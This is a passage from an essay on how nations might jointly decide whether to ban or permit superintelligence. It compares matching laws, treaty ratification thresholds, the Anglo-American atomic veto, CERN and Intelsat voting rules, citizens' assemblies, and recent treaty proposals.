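Matching laws require the fewest new institutions. Each parliament passes an act that takes effect only when the other named parliaments have passed theirs. Some American states have passed a law of this kind, which will change how they choose presidential electors once states with a majority of the electoral votes have adopted it. A British government that feared a one-sided moratorium, as Lord Markham does, could vote for a ban that would bind British companies only after the United States and China had passed equivalent bans. Parliaments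 could also use this method to authorize the technology, with each keeping its ban in force until all of them had voted to lift theirs.

Somebody would have to judge whether the laws really matched, since a ban with a secret exemption for the army could look the same on paper as one without. A larger weakness is that each legislature keeps control of its own law. Congress could remove the condition by an ordinary vote and then permit the project without the others' agreement, so the arrangement would last only as long as every legislature wanted it to.

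A treaty ban, like the Madrid Protocol on Antarctica, would stay in force even if a member repealed its own domestic ban. The members would have to decide how many ratifications are needed to lift the treaty ban, and whether to count states, people or both. The 97 least populous members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 states but have about 4% of the world's people. Counting people alone would let a few very populous countries overrule everyone else. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, counts both. Most of its decisions need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If ending a superintelligence ban required ratification by two-thirds of states containing two-thirds of humankind, China and India could block the change together, and so could 65 small countries.

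The treaty could also specify that a ratification counts only if the country's legislature has voted for it. Otherwise some governments could help lift the ban without a vote. British ministers, for example, can ratify a treaty without one if neither House of Parliament objects in time.

### The veto that neither legislature knew about

Two governments have shared control over a new and extremely dangerous technology before. Britain started its atomic bomb project, Tube Alloys, before the United States started its own, but lacked the resources to finish during the war. On 19 August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which pooled the two efforts. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Neither could pass information about the project to a third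 country without the other's agreement. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

Britain thus had a veto equal to America's, although the United States was paying most of the cost. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

No legislature approved any of this. In April 1954, Churchill told the House of Commons that the matter had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratification "did not arise here or in the United States". Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, also records Clement Attlee, the wartime deputy prime minister, suggesting that the War Cabinet had learned only that some agreement existed, and Churchill did not disagree. Congress found out in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society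 (2013).

Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan on 4 July 1945, at a meeting in the Pentagon. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson said his government agreed, and that the committee took note. The British public voted in a general election the next day without knowing that the weapon existed. The British and American governments had followed a rule of unanimity exactly, but neither country's public had any part in the decision. A superintelligence agreement between presidents and prime ministers could likewise meet a strict test of joint consent without involving the public.

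Britain wanted its veto because it feared that if the United States used atomic bombs in a European war, the enemy would retaliate against Britain. Robert Lovett, the American under secretary of state, gave this explanation to two senators at a meeting in November 1947, which Forrestal recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation*. The veto is relevant to other shared dangers because it gave the country that would suffer from the decision a right to refuse it.

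The memorandum by James Forrestal, the American defense secretary, is mostly about how to get rid of that right. The State Department wanted to scrap the consent clause and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Britain badly needed American money to recover from the war. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said he would have to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the department didn't achieve its aims. Less than two months later, on 7 January 1948, a new arrangement without the veto replaced the Quebec Agreement. The memorandum doesn't prove that Britain gave way because of the threat, and British officials may have had other reasons. But a veto is less useful to a country that depends on the one it is supposed to restrain.

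### Buying and selling a veto

A country with a veto can also use it to extract favors. If five legislatures vote one after another on a project that needs approval from all of them, the last to vote can demand a large part of the profits, because its refusal would waste the other four approvals. The others would expect this, so each would try to vote last.

Some of this bargaining would be healthy. If a legislature refused to approve the project until its citizens were guaranteed access to the cures, it would be correcting the unfairness of one country keeping most of the cures for itself. But if a legislature traded its vote for fighter jets, the vote would not reflect a judgment about safety, and people in other countries would be relying on a check that nobody had carried out. Holding all the votes on the same day would remove the advantage of going last. The members could also agree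 on how to share the benefits before anyone voted on the risk, so that a later refusal was more likely to be about danger. Neither rule would stop a private deal like the one Vandenberg had in mind.

### One state, one vote, or votes by weight

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives each member state one vote whatever its size. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, ordinary questions need a simple majority of those voting. A major new research program needs two-thirds of all the members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Admitting a new country requires a unanimous vote, and amending the convention requires written acceptance from every member.

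Delegates, at most two from each country, cast these votes. A national parliament may have voted on joining, but it doesn't vote again when the council approves a new accelerator. This division of work is sensible for physics, but for superintelligence the later decision would be the one that put everyone at risk. A parliament that had approved the organization years earlier would have known little about the system the delegates were permitting.

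CERN's members can choose which programs to join. A country that stays out of a program doesn't pay for it and normally has no vote on it. Under the same rule, a country that stayed out of a project that might kill everyone would have no vote on it, even though its people would still be in danger.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, weighted its votes instead. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each country's voting weight was based on its expected use of the system, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because its territory included Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee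 that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

It could therefore block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't stop it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

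Weighting votes by use gives the most power to whoever expects to gain the most. That is reasonable for a telephone network, where the heaviest users also pay most of the bills. If the weights followed exposure to the danger, the United States would have about 4% of the votes on a project that could cause human extinction. The 60-day rule would also be a poor one to copy because, although it kept satellite launches on schedule, it would reward the sponsor of a dangerous project for waiting until objections expired.

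### A parliament that can only say yes or no

The European Parliament comes closer to joint decision-making by legislators than CERN or Intelsat does. Voters in 27 countries elect its members, most of whom sit with their political allies rather than by country. A German member can vote against a treaty that the German government negotiated.

The EU can't ratify most international agreements without the European Parliament's consent, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Powers of the European Parliament*. Members can accept or reject an agreement but can't rewrite it. Mańko (2024), in *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*, explains that this role corresponds to the Parliament's powers over ordinary legislation. If members could reject an EU law on a subject, governments shouldn't be able to get around them by putting the same rules in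 a treaty.

Lewik's *consent of the european parliament when negotiating international agreements article 218 tfeu* reproduces the treaty article that lists which agreements need the European Parliament's consent. These include agreements that have important effects on the budget or set up institutions for cooperation, so a superintelligence treaty with its own agency would probably qualify. But the list doesn't apply to agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy, so governments that wanted to avoid a vote would have a motive to describe the treaty as a security pact. The drafters could prevent this, in Europe and elsewhere, by requiring in the treaty that each member's legislature approve any decision to lift the ban.

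The Parliament is a model for combining 27 electorates, but its consent covers the EU alone.

### An assembly chosen by lot

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits within which AI systems operate, but that they didn't yet know how to design a process for this. One candidate is a world citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people picked at random would spend weeks questioning experts before voting.

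A random assembly of 1,000 people would have about 170 members from China, 180 from India, 40 from the United States and 8 from Britain. It would include people whose governments had no seat anywhere else. It would also be large enough to reflect world opinion fairly well. If 55% of humankind would oppose a project after hearing the evidence, the assembly would fail to produce a majority against it less than 0.1% of the time. With 200 members, the size of the European assembly that Lacey describes, it would fail about 9% of the time.

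The calculation depends on people answering freely and hearing fair evidence. A member from a dictatorship might fear punishment for voting the wrong way, so the ballot would have to be secret. Whoever chose the expert witnesses could influence the result more than any member, and developers know the most about their own systems. The assembly might let each side name some of the witnesses.

If the assembly only gave advice, it could embarrass a government but not stop it. If its agreement were necessary, a few hundred unelected people could block something that several parliaments wanted. That seems hard to defend for a trade treaty, but it is easier to defend when most of the people at risk would otherwise have no say, especially if legislatures must also approve. The assembly could then refuse the project but not authorize it on its own. People who distrusted the assembly would still have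 the protection of their own parliament, if it was one of those voting.

### What people have proposed for superintelligence

The same OpenAI essay contained the best-known early proposal for an international authority, an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would inspect AI systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits of them and restrict their deployment. It could therefore permit or hold back a superintelligent system. The proposal did not include a vote by any legislature on such decisions.

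Enthusiasm for a single agency faded quickly. By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicted a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead, some open to every country and some limited to small groups. A patchwork can share research and set technical standards without much trouble, but it is badly suited to authorization, because governments that dislike one body's decision can take the question to another or create a new one. So permission for a dangerous project has to depend on a particular body or set of votes.

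Other writers have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It would ban superintelligence and the training of any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

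An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. That body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. In an emergency, its director alone could change the training limits, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

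The United States and China could therefore raise the limits whenever they both wanted to, without a vote in any legislature. The ban on superintelligence would remain. But the drafters admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, so whoever sets the limits also decides much of the risk. They suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, but leave the details open. The US Senate would presumably vote on joining the agreement, and other legislatures might too.

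The drafters defend the council's small size on practical grounds, arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers and that two governments can change the rules faster than 190. Their proposal allows for adding other countries later. Until then, the council could invite selected member countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information, which is better access than most outsiders get under CERN's rules. Those countries would have no vote, though, and the two voting countries contain about 22% of the world's population.

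Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has proposed an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence, instead of a ban. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which together have about 9% of the world's people.

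The United States would hold 52% of the shares, which carry the votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost 15% more of the votes to reach two-thirds, so the founders could pass a major decision by themselves only if nearly all of them agreed.

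Deploying a model and releasing it for anyone to download both count as major decisions. Starting a training run doesn't, although all development would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. This is a serious gap if the danger begins during training. America's partners would have some protection because each founder's leaders could shut down the project's data centers. Governors appointed by the member governments would make the major decisions. National legislatures might approve the treaty but wouldn't vote on the system it produced.

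The proposal describes its own membership as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Its defense is that the likely alternative is a single country making all the decisions. That is a fair reason to prefer nine governments to one, but it doesn't explain why people in the other countries should accept what the nine decide.

Some legislators want a say in the decision. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of extinction from superintelligence and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which wrote the British bill. The Canadians have good reason to seek an international rule, since a Canadian ban wouldn't reach the developers in California. But the lawmakers signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their parliaments.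 Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence and negotiate a treaty with other countries. He proposes no procedure for lifting the ban, so his plan doesn't settle who could later permit development.

World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists what happened over three days. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing. None of these events gave any country a vote on what another may build, and the countries were represented by their governments rather than their legislatures.

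Aguirre wanted something more practical, so he called on every country to require a license before a company develops or releases a powerful system, and to bar from its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. A national regulator in each country would grant the license. If the United States, the EU and India all did this, a company that wanted to sell in all of them would need three approvals. This would only partly resemble a set of matching laws, because a refusal from India would keep the product out of India without stopping the training.

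### Countries that stay outside

A joint ban is of little use if someone outside it can build the technology. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Under the proposed agreement, members would therefore act against development anywhere.

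Computer chips offer the easiest way to do this. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. Members could refuse to sell chips or the machines to countries outside the agreement. The institute's draft would go further by denying those countries any AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and finally take steps to disrupt the work.

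These measures need different justifications. A country can normally decide what it exports, so refusing to sell chips to an outsider takes away little that the outsider had a right to. Sabotaging or bombing a data center is coercion, and under the all-subjected principle the people it coerces have a claim to a say in the rules it enforces. A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined, so the coalition would need another justification, such as the right to defend its own people against a deadly threat. That argument is convincing if the outsider is close to building a system that could kill everyone, but much less so if it is running hospital software on forbidden chips.

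Members of a coalition that bans superintelligence can say that they accept the restriction they enforce. The founders of Forethought's proposed project would be in a weaker position, because they would be building the technology while pressing others not to. The plan tries to make up for this by offering countries that agree not to train the most powerful models cheap access to the project's AI systems, some of its shares, and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI products. Agreeing might be a good bargain for a poor country, but it couldn't enforce the promise against an alliance that possessed superintelligence, and only the founders could switch the system off.

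### Is agreement among the builders enough?

Only a few states could build superintelligence soon, so a ban that all of them joined and enforced might work. But an agreement among those states to let one of them build it would not give them authority over everyone else it put at risk. If every factory on a river agreed that one of them could release a poison, the people who drank the water downstream would still have a complaint.

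States that can build the technology also have the most to gain from it, so they are poor judges of whether others should bear the risk. Adding countries from the supply chain doesn't solve this. Forethought suggests that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could win seats by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. Nigeria has no comparable threat to make, even though it has more people than the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany combined and they would face the same danger.

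Under one arrangement, the countries building the technology could start a ban by themselves but could lift it only if the legislatures of a large majority of other countries voted to consent. The builders might refuse to join on those terms, because countries that had invested nothing could then keep them from a technology worth trillions of dollars. A guaranteed share of the benefits would give the other countries a reason to vote yes once the evidence of safety was good, and a two-thirds threshold would keep a few holdouts from blocking the project forever.

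The builders might prefer to begin with a small group and promise everyone else a larger role later. Intelsat kept a promise of this kind. The United States had accepted from the start that the members would renegotiate, and under the permanent agreements of 1973 it lost management of the system and accepted a 40% cap on its votes. Forethought likewise proposes replacing its first treaty within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States gave up control of Intelsat while it still needed other countries' customers and ground stations. A country or alliance that already had superintelligence might need nothing from other countries, so they would have to secure their votes before it was built.
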